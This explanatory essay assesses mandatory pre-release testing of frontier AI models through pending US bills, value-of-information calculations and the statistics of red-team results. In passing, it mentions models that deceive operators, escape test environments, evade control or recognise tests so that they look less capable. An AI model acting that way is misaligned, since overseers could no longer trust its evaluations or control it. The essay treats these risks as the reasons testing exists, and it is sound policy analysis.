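# The value of information from mandatory testing of frontier AI models before release

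## Testing requirements for frontier AI and how federal rules are costed

A testing mandate for frontier AI is a law requiring that an AI model be tested for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its developer releases it. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time; in late 2026 the American ones come mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Makers of drugs and aircraft have long had to meet similar requirements, but in the United States those for AI exist so far mostly as bills and voluntary arrangements. Most safety rules, such as seat belt requirements, protect people directly, whereas a testing mandate produces information, which protects nobody until someone acts on it. Evaluating a mandate therefore requires both the method economists use to value information and the standard procedure federal agencies use to weigh a rule's costs and benefits.

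Lawmakers have not settled which AI models count as frontier models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training, including later fine-tuning. An earlier House draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), puts its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The White House relies on a classified test of a model's hacking ability. Counting operations is easy, but the count is a rough guide to danger because a model's ability depends on much besides the size of its training run. Measured ability is a closer guide, but someone has to test a model to determine whether the testing requirements apply to it.

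### What testers look for, and who they are

Most pre-release tests examine a model's dangerous abilities, its tendency to misbehave, or its safeguards. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help design a biological weapon or break into a computer network, testers set it hard tasks and see how far it gets. To find out whether it tends to behave badly without being asked to, for instance by deceiving the people who run it, they put it in situations where misbehaving would benefit it and watch what it does. To find out whether its safeguards hold, they play the attacker and try to get past the refusals, filters and monitoring that keep users from its dangerous abilities. A model with a dangerous ability may still be acceptable if its safeguards are strong, but it may be unacceptable if the developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the model, because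 anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

The FRONTIER Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in ways that amount to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or evading its developer's or user's control. The June draft has the same casualty and damage thresholds.

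Developers do most of the testing themselves. They know their models best and have full access to them, but they also have a financial interest in a clean result. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test some models by arrangement with the developers. Government testers include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), an aide to Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee suggested dividing the work. Tests for help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, the aide said, while a third-party tester might have the expertise to check whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments.

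### US policy in December 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up voluntary federal testing. Agencies are to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and a model that crosses the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency, rather than a civilian body, decides which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "trusted partners". According to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, public release typically follows the partner phase, so the delay before public release can exceed 30 days.

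The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* predicts that participation will be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The government can also compel companies by other means. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

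In September, six companies signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls, adding a second set of voluntary commitments. They have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

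California, New York and Illinois have enacted binding frontier AI laws, but *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under California's SB 53, the model for the other two, developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a response to the dilemma that governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for more evidence. The law is therefore also a way to gather information, but it mainly produces evidence for future policy and gives no state official the power to hold back a model that tests badly.

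Members of Congress have proposed going further, but none of their proposals is law. The June draft of the Great American AI Act led in July to the narrower FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the House referred to two committees; LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after that. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar began negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers. Its terms were known only through leaks, which *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised. Those talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a set of principles in October. Three proposals followed in early December: a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy;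 Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act; and a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these three.

| Proposal | Does it require testing? | Who tests | After a bad result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June) | Indirectly: developers publish how they judge whether a model poses a catastrophic risk | Developers | No release decision described; fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety requirements | Roll Call |
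| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Yes, but outside assessment is periodic and covers only the largest developers | Developers, then licensed private verifiers | Corrective action; an emergency order if catastrophe is imminent | U.S. House of Representatives |
| Senate draft (no text) | Probably; Klobuchar insists on it | In dispute | Government may block release; the company may sue | Stan |
| Cantwell principles (no bill text) | Yes, continuously | Government and third parties | Undecided; perhaps civil or criminal penalties | Roll Call |
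| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Yes, before internal or external use | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce secretary may block release | Hashim and colleagues |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, as a condition of a licence | Private verifiers | No approval, no release | Hashim and colleagues |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Yes, under a federal evaluation regime | Private verifiers | Government may block dangerous models | Hashim and colleagues |

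Only some of these are testing mandates in the strict sense, and the details matter. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer must publish a report with the results of its own risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" release, so publication on launch day is enough. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also retain a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months on a schedule that isn't tied to model releases. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers it a strength that verifiers judge whether a developer's safety framework is adequate and that the bill writes no detailed technical standards into law. That flexibility also means a new model can reach the public before any outsider has examined it.

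Under the bill, once a verifier finds a problem, the developer has 14 days to describe its fixes, and the verifier has seven more days to say whether they are adequate. If the verifier sees an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the commerce secretary, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The verifier applies a cost-benefit test, under which risk mitigation is acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The bill does not provide a method for measuring benefits and risk on the same scale.

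The SAFE draft comes closest to a true mandate because government staff would test each model before anyone uses it, even inside the company. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem given how fast AI is developing.

### How an agency weighs a rule

If Congress passed one of these bills, an agency (in most versions, part of the Commerce Department) would have to write the detailed rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would follow the ordinary procedure of publishing a proposal and taking public comments. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, also requires agencies to prepare a regulatory impact analysis for any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year. A rule that delayed releases by companies of this size could easily cross that threshold. The analysis describes what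 the rule would do, whom it would affect, and its benefits and costs, in money where possible. The White House budget office reviews the analysis and gives guidance on how to write one in Circular A-4. The requirement applies to agencies, not Congress, so legislators can pass a testing mandate without estimating its cost.

The agency starts from a baseline, which is the world as it would be without the rule. If a developer would have run a test anyway, the agency attributes neither the test's findings nor its costs to the rule, so the voluntary reviews and the newly hired auditors belong in the baseline. The agency then considers alternatives, such as a shorter testing period, private testers instead of government ones, or disclosure alone. For each, it estimates net benefits, which are total benefits minus total costs, both measured against the baseline. Suppose a 90-day test prevents $900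 million of expected harm and costs $700 million, while a 30-day test prevents $600 million and costs $200 million. The longer test prevents more harm, but the shorter one is the better rule on these figures because its net benefit is $400 million, compared with $200 million for the longer test.

Such figures depend heavily on how often the test produces false positives and false negatives. A false positive is an acceptable model that the test flags, and the harm is mostly that people wait longer for something that would have benefited them. A false negative is a dangerous model that passes, and the harm it goes on to do may be worse because people believe it has been checked. If testers lower the bar for flagging a model, they catch more dangerous models but also flag more acceptable ones. How much of one error to accept for less of the other depends on how common dangerous models are, how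 much damage they would do, and what the government or the developer does when a model is flagged.

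## How to calculate what a test is worth

The value of information combines these quantities into a single figure. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, set out the method, and Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) developed it. Howard objected that the existing mathematical theory of information covered only probabilities and left out what was at stake. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit of information whether or not anyone has money on it, but only someone who can still bet on the toss has a reason to pay to learn the result.

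Suppose someone must choose an action without knowing a fact that matters. If they choose now, they take the action with the best expected outcome, meaning the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If they see some evidence first, they can take whichever action is best given the result. The value of the information is the expected outcome of deciding after the evidence minus the expected outcome of deciding now. With outcomes measured as losses:

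V = (lowest expected loss if deciding now) − (lowest expected loss given each result, averaged over the possible results)

The decider calculates a test's value before seeing the result, so a test can be worth buying even if it will most likely confirm what everyone already thought.

Macauley (2005), in *The Value of Information*, uses a textbook case about a farmer whose crop is worth $50,000. Harvesting everything today leaves $40,000 after costs. Spreading the work over two days is cheaper and leaves $45,000, but heavy rain tomorrow would cut that to $22,500. A farmer who puts the chance of heavy rain at 10% should spread the work, for an expected $42,750. With a forecast that is never wrong, the farmer would harvest everything today if heavy rain was coming and spread the work otherwise, for an expected $44,500. The forecast is worth the difference, $1,750.

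Perfect information is a forecast that is never wrong. No real test provides it, but its value is easy to calculate and sets an upper limit on the value of any real test, because someone who knows the truth can always do at least as well as someone who has only partial evidence. If a test costs more than that limit, a government can reject it without studying its accuracy.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a government must decide whether a developer may release a new frontier model without restrictions. It estimates a 2% chance (the prior, p) that the model is dangerous, meaning that unrestricted release would lead to a catastrophe costing $500 billion (L). It can instead restrict the model, for instance to vetted users. Restriction prevents the catastrophe completely, but costs $20 billion in lost benefits (M) whether or not the model is dangerous.

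Without a test, release has an expected loss of p·L, or $10 billion, and restriction costs M, or $20 billion, so the government should allow release. The two options cost the same when p equals M/L, which is 4% here, and restriction is better only when p is higher.

With perfect information, the government would restrict the model only in the 2% of cases where it is dangerous. Its expected loss would be 2% of $20 billion, or $0.4 billion. Perfect information is therefore worth $9.6 billion, which is p·(L − M).

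Now suppose the available test has a sensitivity (s) of 0.6, so that it flags 60% of dangerous models, and a false-positive rate (f) of 0.1, so that it also flags 10% of acceptable ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 20 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 12 of them and pass 8. Of the 980 acceptable models it would flag 98 and pass 882. That makes 110 flagged models, 12 of them dangerous, and 890 models that pass, 8 of them dangerous. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answers directly:

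P(dangerous, given a flag) = p·s / [p·s + (1 − p)·f] = 0.012 / 0.110 = 10.9%

P(dangerous, given a pass) = p·(1 − s) / [p·(1 − s) + (1 − p)·(1 − f)] = 0.008 / 0.890 = 0.9%

A flagged model has a 10.9% chance of being dangerous. This is well above the 4% threshold, so the government should restrict the model, even though nearly nine in ten flagged models are acceptable. A model that passes has a 0.9% chance of being dangerous, so the government should allow its release.

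Following this policy, the government restricts 11% of the time, at an expected cost of $2.2 billion, and releases a dangerous model 0.8% of the time, at an expected cost of $4 billion. The total is $6.2 billion, compared with $10 billion without the test, so the test is worth $3.8 billion. The same figure comes from a formula that separates the test's successes from its false alarms:

V = p·s·(L − M) − (1 − p)·f·M = $5.76 billion − $1.96 billion = $3.8 billion

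The first term covers dangerous models that the test catches, each of which saves the government L and costs it M. The second term covers acceptable models that the government restricts unnecessarily. Although the test catches 60% of dangerous models, it delivers only about 40% of the value of perfect information, because false alarms cancel a third of the savings from catching them. Each percentage point of sensitivity is worth $96 million here, so a test that understates what models can do loses value quickly.

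### Why free information is never worth less than zero

The test in the example helps, but it isn't obvious that a worse test couldn't do harm by misleading the government. For a single decider who understands the test and may ignore it, a free test can't do harm on average. The proof is short:

1. Call the action that looks best today the default. Whatever the test result, the decider can still take the default.
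2. So for each result, the best available action has an expected loss no higher than the default's expected loss given that result.
3. Average both of these over all the results, weighting each result by its probability. The average for the best available action is the expected loss of deciding after the test. The average for the default is its expected loss today, because the revised probabilities average out to the prior. (In the example, 11% of 10.9% plus 89% of 0.9% comes to 2%.)
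4. Deciding after the test therefore has an expected loss no higher than deciding today, and V is zero or more.

If the default remains the best action after every possible result, the two sides in step 2 are equal and V is zero. Suppose the government's prior is 0.5% instead of 2%. The test still flags six in ten dangerous models, but a flag now raises the probability of danger to only 2.9%. That is below the threshold, so the government should release the model whatever the test finds, and the test has no value.

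The proof fails if the decision-maker has to follow the test result. With a prior of 0.5%, a law that made the government restrict every flagged model would prevent an expected $1.44 billion in losses from catastrophes and cost $1.99 billion in false alarms, a net loss of $550 million per model. The less judgement the MONITOR Act's verifiers may use, the closer its approval requirement would come to such an automatic rule.

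The proof also covers only a single decision-maker who gets information without expense or delay. Developers who expect a test may change their behaviour, in which case the information can leave people worse off. A test that delays a release also falls outside the proof, even if the testers charge nothing.

### When restriction is the default

If the prior is above 4%, the government should restrict the model unless something changes its mind. A flag then makes no difference, and the test has value only because a pass may allow the government to release a model that it would otherwise have held back. At a prior of 5%, a pass lowers the probability of danger to 2.3%, which is enough. The formula becomes:

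V = (1 − p)·(1 − f)·M − p·(1 − s)·(L − M)

At 5%, clearing acceptable models saves $17.1 billion and releasing dangerous ones by mistake costs an extra $9.6 billion, so the test is worth $7.5 billion. Only false negatives now count against the test, because the government would have restricted the false positives anyway. A developer who opposes testing when release is the default would have good reason to ask for it if restriction became the default, just as drug makers run trials because they can't sell their drugs without them.

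The table shows how the values change with the prior, all else as before.

| Prior | Best action without a test | Value of perfect information | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Release | $2.4 billion | $0 |
| 1% | Release | $4.8 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 2% | Release | $9.6 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 4% | Either | $19.2 billion | $9.6 billion |
| 5% | Restrict | $19.0 billion | $7.5 billion |
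| 8% | Restrict | $18.4 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 10% | Restrict | $18.0 billion | $0 |

Both columns peak at 4%, where the government has no reason to prefer either action and a little evidence can change its decision. The farmer's forecast follows the same pattern. Macauley shows that it is worth most, almost $3,900, when the chance of rain is about 22% and the farmer has no reason to prefer either choice, and that it is worth nothing to a farmer who is already certain.

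If the initial probability that a model is dangerous is 10%, the test has no value, while perfect information is still worth $18 billion. The test misses 40% of dangerous models, so even a model that passes is too likely to be dangerous to justify release.

### The rodent cancer test

Chemical regulators faced a similar problem decades ago. To find out whether a chemical causes cancer in people, laboratories dose rats and mice for about two years and then look for tumours. This test, called the lifetime rodent bioassay, is slow and expensive, and its results may not apply to people. In 1988 Lester Lave and colleagues asked in *Nature* whether those results were worth having.

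Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, call the 1988 study a classic example of the method and describe how it worked. Lave's team made a two-by-two table of whether a chemical causes cancer in humans and whether the bioassay comes out positive. The 12, 8, 98 and 882 models in the AI example are laid out the same way. From the table, the team calculated the expected value of the bioassay's imperfect information and compared running the bioassay with not testing. They concluded that the bioassay was not cost-effective for most chemicals.

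*Screening Toxic Chemicals*, a paper from the same year, used a similar model to work out how accurate such a test has to be. The answer depends on the test's sensitivity, false-positive rate and price, and on what it costs society to clear a chemical that causes cancer or reject one that doesn't. The best test is therefore not necessarily the most accurate or the cheapest.

Later evidence on the bioassay's accuracy helps explain why it could be poor value. According to *Implications of the lack of accuracy of the lifetime rodent bioassay* (2003), if regulators count a tumour finding in any sex or species as a positive, the bioassay flags nine of the ten known human carcinogens that laboratories had tested, but also an implausibly high 22% of all chemicals. If, for illustration, 5% of chemicals caused cancer in people and the test caught 90% of them, correct flags would make up 4.5% of all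 chemicals and false ones 17.5%, so about four flags in five would be wrong. Because the 90% estimate rests on only ten carcinogens, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

The conclusion about the bioassay doesn't apply to frontier AI, because a test is worth more when more is at stake, while its price stays mostly the same. The US inventory of chemicals has more than 86,000 entries, and little may be at stake for many of them. There are few frontier models, and each could affect a great many people. Accuracy is even harder to measure for AI tests than for the bioassay, because AI testers don't have even ten models that are known to have caused a catastrophe.

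The 1988 study also left out time. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2023) notes that none of the earlier toxicology papers it reviewed had counted how long a test takes, and that practical applications were lacking. Hagiwara and colleagues, several of whom worked at the agency, added time to the method. EPA's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP* used their version to compare chemical assessments based on the traditional two-year rodent study with ETAP, which relies on a five-day animal study that measures changes in gene activity. ETAP's results are presumably less certain.

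In one scenario from EPA (2023), the best decision without further data leaves society with $293 billion in expected health damage and control costs over 20 years. Removing all uncertainty about the chemical's average toxicity would save $154 billion. Before counting delay, a quick assessment that takes six months would save $133 billion, and a traditional one that takes eight years would save $143 billion, only $10 billion more. Once the agency subtracted the cost of waiting, the quick assessment was worth $121 billion and the traditional one minus $26 billion. EPA preferred the quick method in most of its scenarios. The agency developed that method itself, which is a reason for some caution, but the gap in this scenario is large enough to leave a lot of room for error.

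### What if nobody can estimate the prior?

The most serious objection to using this method for AI is that the prior is not based on any observed frequency. Weather forecasters have records of past rain, and toxicologists have at least a few known carcinogens, but no frontier model has caused a $500 billion catastrophe. An analyst could therefore replace the 2% in the example with 0.5% to make the test look worthless, or with 4% to make it look valuable.

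Decision theorists usually reply that a prior describes what the decider believes and needn't be a frequency. In the farming example, as Macauley points out, farmers may hold different probabilities for the same rain. This justifies using such a prior in the calculation, but the answer can still be wrong. A farmer who is certain that it won't rain will put no value on a forecast, even though rain may still soak the crop. Likewise, a government that is sure its developers' models are safe would value testing at zero.

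A better reply is to leave p open and see how much the calculation still settles. This is easiest with odds, the probability that a model is dangerous divided by the probability that it isn't. In the example, a flag multiplies the odds by s/f, which is 6, and a pass multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f), which is about 0.44. The threshold of 4% is odds of 1 to 24. A flag can raise the odds above that threshold only if p is above about 0.7%, and a pass can bring them below it only if p is under about 8.6%. Outside that range, no result from this test should change the decision. If testing costs $1 billion per model in total, it pays for itself only if p is between 1.0% and 8.1%. People who can't agree on a value for p may still agree on whether it falls in a range that wide.

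Whatever the prior and however terrible the catastrophe, no test can save the government more than $20 billion, because it can always eliminate the danger by restricting the model at that cost. A larger harm can also make a test less valuable, so advocates of testing can go wrong when they reason from the size of the harm alone. If the catastrophe would cost $5 trillion instead of $500 billion, the threshold drops to 0.4%. With a prior of 2%, the government should then restrict the model without waiting for a test, because even a pass would leave a 0.9% chance of danger, which is above the threshold. The tenfold increase in harm reduces the value of this test from $3.8 billion to zero, though a much more sensitive test would still be worth a great deal.

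Some tests can be compared without knowing the prior probability p that a model is dangerous. If one test catches more dangerous models than another without raising more false alarms, it is worth at least as much for any value of p.

*A Decision Analytic Framework for Considering the Economic Value of Improved Risk Assessment Data* (Ruder and Roman, 2012) is a precedent for treating the prior as a range. It re-examines an EPA rule on lead in homes. The agency had two models of how lead in dust and soil gets into children's blood. One implied that strict standards would bring $173 billion in net benefits, and the other implied that they would bring a net loss of $35 billion. Ruder and Roman found that if the first model had a 25% chance of being right, medium standards were the best choice without more data, with expected net benefits of $19 billion. Knowing which model was right would raise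 the expected net benefits to $43.3 billion, so perfect information was worth $24.3 billion.

They then varied the first model's prior probability, originally 25%, from 10% to 90%, and the accuracy of the new data from 50% to 90%. The value of the data stayed substantial only if the data were right at least 80% of the time and the first model's prior was below 50%. With their payoffs and the original 25% prior, the data are worth about $17 billion if they pick the right model 90% of the time, about $10 billion at 80%, and less than $3 billion at 60%. In this case, accuracy mattered at least as much as the disputed prior.

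Some critics would refuse to use probabilities at all for harms like these. A government could guard against the worst case by restricting every model. An imperfect test would then have no value, because a pass never rules the worst case out. Hagiwara and colleagues model a less extreme regulator, who ignores the cost of controls and acts only when fairly sure that a risk is above a fixed target. If the evidence doesn't settle whether the risk is above or below the target, this regulator asks for more tests, including some that a regulator who weighed costs and benefits wouldn't pay for. Both approaches avoid naming the probability at which restriction does more good than harm, but the worst-case rule gives up the benefits of every safe model, and the other approach still requires someone to choose the target.

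It may be more useful to break the prior into parts that people can argue about separately. For a catastrophe, a model must have a dangerous ability, and someone (or the model itself) must use it to cause great harm. A 10% chance of the ability and a 20% chance that it would lead to catastrophe give a prior of 2%, but so do a 50% chance of the ability and a 4% chance that it would lead to catastrophe. Tests of ability address only the first part. A test that detected the ability perfectly would be worth $8 billion in the first case but nothing in the second, because a model known to have the ability would just reach the 4% threshold.

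Ruder and Roman found a similar drop in a second case, on two toxic chemicals in vehicle exhaust. Perfect information about people's exposure was worth $93 million when Ruder and Roman treated the chemicals' toxicity as known, but only $9 million when they allowed for uncertainty about it. Information about toxicity was then worth $118 million. Similarly, for some AI models, learning how often people would misuse a dangerous ability, and how well safeguards would stop them, may be worth more than measuring the ability more precisely.

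## What a clean result shows when the harm is rare

The worked example assumed that the test catches 60% of dangerous models. In practice, sensitivity depends partly on how many requests testers send the model. Many dangerous behaviours appear in only a small share of a model's responses, so a short test can miss them by chance. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to one in 1,000 requests of a certain kind. Testers who send it 520 such requests have a 59% chance of seeing nothing wrong. This sampling error produces false negatives even when testers ask the right questions.

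### The rule of three

Surgeons have the same problem with new operations. If a surgeon performs one 100 times without a death, its true death rate could still be as high as 3%. This follows from a rule that James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983): if something hasn't happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, its true probability could be as high as 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995).

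The 3 comes from the chance of a clean record. If each case has a probability p of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance that none of n cases does is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the surgeon would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one death.

By the same reasoning, if none of 520 prompts produces a harmful response, the upper limit on the rate of harmful responses is 0.57%, or about one in 174. That limit would be reassuring for rude replies but not for help with a biological weapon, since a model just under it would give such help thousands of times in a million requests.

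### The likelihood ratio of a clean sheet

To decide whether to allow a release, a government needs to know how far a clean result should lower the probability that the model is unsafe, which an upper limit doesn't provide. Let p_u be the harm rate of an unsafe model (the share of trials in which it does something harmful), and p_s the harm rate of an acceptable one.

1. In a single trial, the unsafe model does nothing harmful with probability 1 − p_u, and the acceptable model with probability 1 − p_s.
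2. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean sheet over n trials is (1 − p_u)^n for the unsafe model and (1 − p_s)^n for the acceptable one.
3. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a clean sheet:

Likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model is unsafe after a clean result are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio, which was 0.44 for a pass in the worked example. A clean result is strong evidence of safety when the ratio is near zero and no evidence when it is 1.

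For small harm rates, the ratio is close to e^(−n(p_u − p_s)), where n(p_u − p_s) is the number of extra harmful responses testers should expect from an unsafe model compared with a safe one. When harm is so rare that they should expect almost none from either model, the ratio is close to 1 and a clean result is only weak evidence of safety.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works out the implications for AI testing, using what Kaur describes as a special case of the 1983 result. The table assumes a test the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, and an acceptable model that does harm half as often as an unsafe one.

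| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Chance that it gives a clean sheet on 520 prompts | Likelihood ratio of that clean sheet | Clean trials needed before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 0.77 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 0.97 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.997 | 921,028 |

Someone who began with even odds that the model is unsafe and then saw 520 clean responses would put the chance that it is unsafe at about 7% in the top row, 44% in the second and 49% in the third.

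### How many clean trials justify a release

The last column comes from comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Kaur divides the cost of releasing an unsafe model by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and calls for release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are no higher than one divided by that cost ratio. The clean sheet must therefore satisfy:

Likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (cost ratio × prior odds)

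If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the prior odds are even, the likelihood ratio must be 0.01 or lower to justify release. Reaching that ratio requires 915 clean trials at a harm rate of 1%, and about ten times as many for each tenfold drop in the rate.

These sample sizes depend heavily on the assumptions. At a harm rate of 0.1%, 4,603 clean trials would be enough, instead of 9,204, if an acceptable model never did the harmful thing. If it did so 90% as often as an unsafe model, testers would need about 46,000. The prior and the costs matter more. In the worked example, releasing an unsafe model costs $480 billion more than restricting it, and restricting an acceptable one costs $20 billion, a ratio of 24. With those costs and a 5% prior that the model is unsafe, 467 clean trials would be enough at the same harm rate. With a 2% prior, the government should release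 the model without testing. Legislators who fixed a number of trials in law would be making assumptions about all of these quantities, even if they had not discussed them.

An acceptable model with a harm rate of 0.05% has only a 1% chance of getting through 9,204 trials without a harmful response. A regulator who required that result would hold back nearly every such model, so a test this long needs a pass mark that allows some failures.

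How much a single failure should count also depends on the harm rate. Kaur finds that, on 520 prompts, one failure and a clean result are equally strong evidence when the unsafe model's rate is 0.133%. Below that rate, the failure is stronger evidence. At 0.01%, a clean result leaves the odds that the model is unsafe almost unchanged, while one harmful response nearly doubles them. Above 0.133%, the clean result is stronger evidence. Above about 0.27%, a single failure is evidence that the model is safe, because an unsafe model would probably have failed more often. At a rate of 1%, an unsafe model would be expected to give about five harmful responses, so seeing only one cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by about 85%.

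Kaur then compared these requirements with eight published test suites, which have between 250 and 2,100 prompts each. If a model's harm rate is 1%, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of finding no harm below 5%, and seven of the eight are large enough. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a suite needs 2,995 prompts, and none of the eight is that large. The suites are worse at comparing models. If an old model's harm rate is 1% and a new one's is 0.5%, the suites have between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting the improvement. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each model.

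The audit is a poor guide to the quality of the suites, because Kaur used only the size of each. Two of them aren't designed to draw out harmful responses. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests, and the questions in SafetyBench are multiple choice. But size alone makes a clean result from any of the suites weak evidence about a one-in-10,000 danger.

Testers could write more prompts, and 92,097 trials may be feasible for single questions that machines can ask and grade. Kaur assumes a practical limit of 100,000. Another option is to count near misses. If graders also mark borderline responses as failures, they will record a higher failure rate, which takes fewer trials to measure. But someone then has to show that models with more near misses also cause more real harm.

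### When the trials aren't independent

These figures assume that trials are independent, but test prompts rarely are. Developers of test suites often write a few dozen templates and reword each one many times. A model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the next, so the later prompts add little information. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between responses within the group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

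Published results often leave out the information readers need to make the correction. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a harmful response from its Claude 2 model. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but didn't report how many of those were harmful. Kaur points out that the missing figure is the one that matters to users, because they receive responses. The opposite mistake is to count every message from a skilled attacker as a separate trial, when 100 messages that each build on the last reply make up only one.

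Even if the test prompts are independent, they may leave out the kind of request that causes most dangerous responses. A clean result then puts no limit on the harm rate in actual use, however many prompts were tested. Kaur found that prompts within AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, were about three times as similar to one another as to a sample of 9,089 real user queries. That isn't necessarily a fault, because the suites imitate attackers and most users aren't attackers. Researchers would need a large public collection of real attacks to measure how well the suites imitate attackers, and Kaur knows of none.

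*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to predict rare failures from a small test. Researchers estimate how likely each test query is to draw out the behaviour, rather than only counting failures, and use the pattern among the riskiest queries to predict results for a much larger number. This could extend predictions to billions of queries, more than anyone could run before release. The method still requires test queries that resemble later ones, and its predictions can be wrong if the test set contains too few of the most dangerous queries.

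### Tests of ability can need only a few runs

For some dangers, testers want to know whether a model can do the harmful task at all, rather than how often it causes harm on ordinary prompts. Someone who wants to break into a power company's network will try repeatedly and needs the model to succeed only once.

Kaur's formula also applies to these tests. Let q₁ be the chance that a testing campaign succeeds against a dangerous model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. Each independent campaign that fails multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one failed campaign multiplies the odds by 0.11, and three multiply them by about 0.001. Three failed campaigns are then better evidence than 9,204 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%.

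These percentages are illustrations, and a high success rate isn't enough on its own. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, five failures in a row reduce the odds only to 13% of what they were. Testers can estimate q₁ by running the campaign on a model they know has the ability, but Kaur found that laboratories almost never publish the result. Weak elicitation, or a model that recognises the test, would make the true q₁ lower than the estimate.

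AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, gave a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview ten attempts at each of two simulated company networks. The model broke into one six times and into the other, which no model had solved before, three times. A single success would have shown that the model could break into that network. Failures are harder to interpret. A model with a 30% chance of success per attempt will fail three times in a row 34% of the time and ten times in a row 3% of the time.

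Long tests are expensive, so it makes sense to concentrate attempts where they are most informative. *Knowing When to Stop* describes a method that repeats a task until the estimate is precise enough. In a test of 200 tasks with ten attempts planned for each, it cut between 57% and 97% of the attempts. It is more cautious with weak models, where a rare success matters most.

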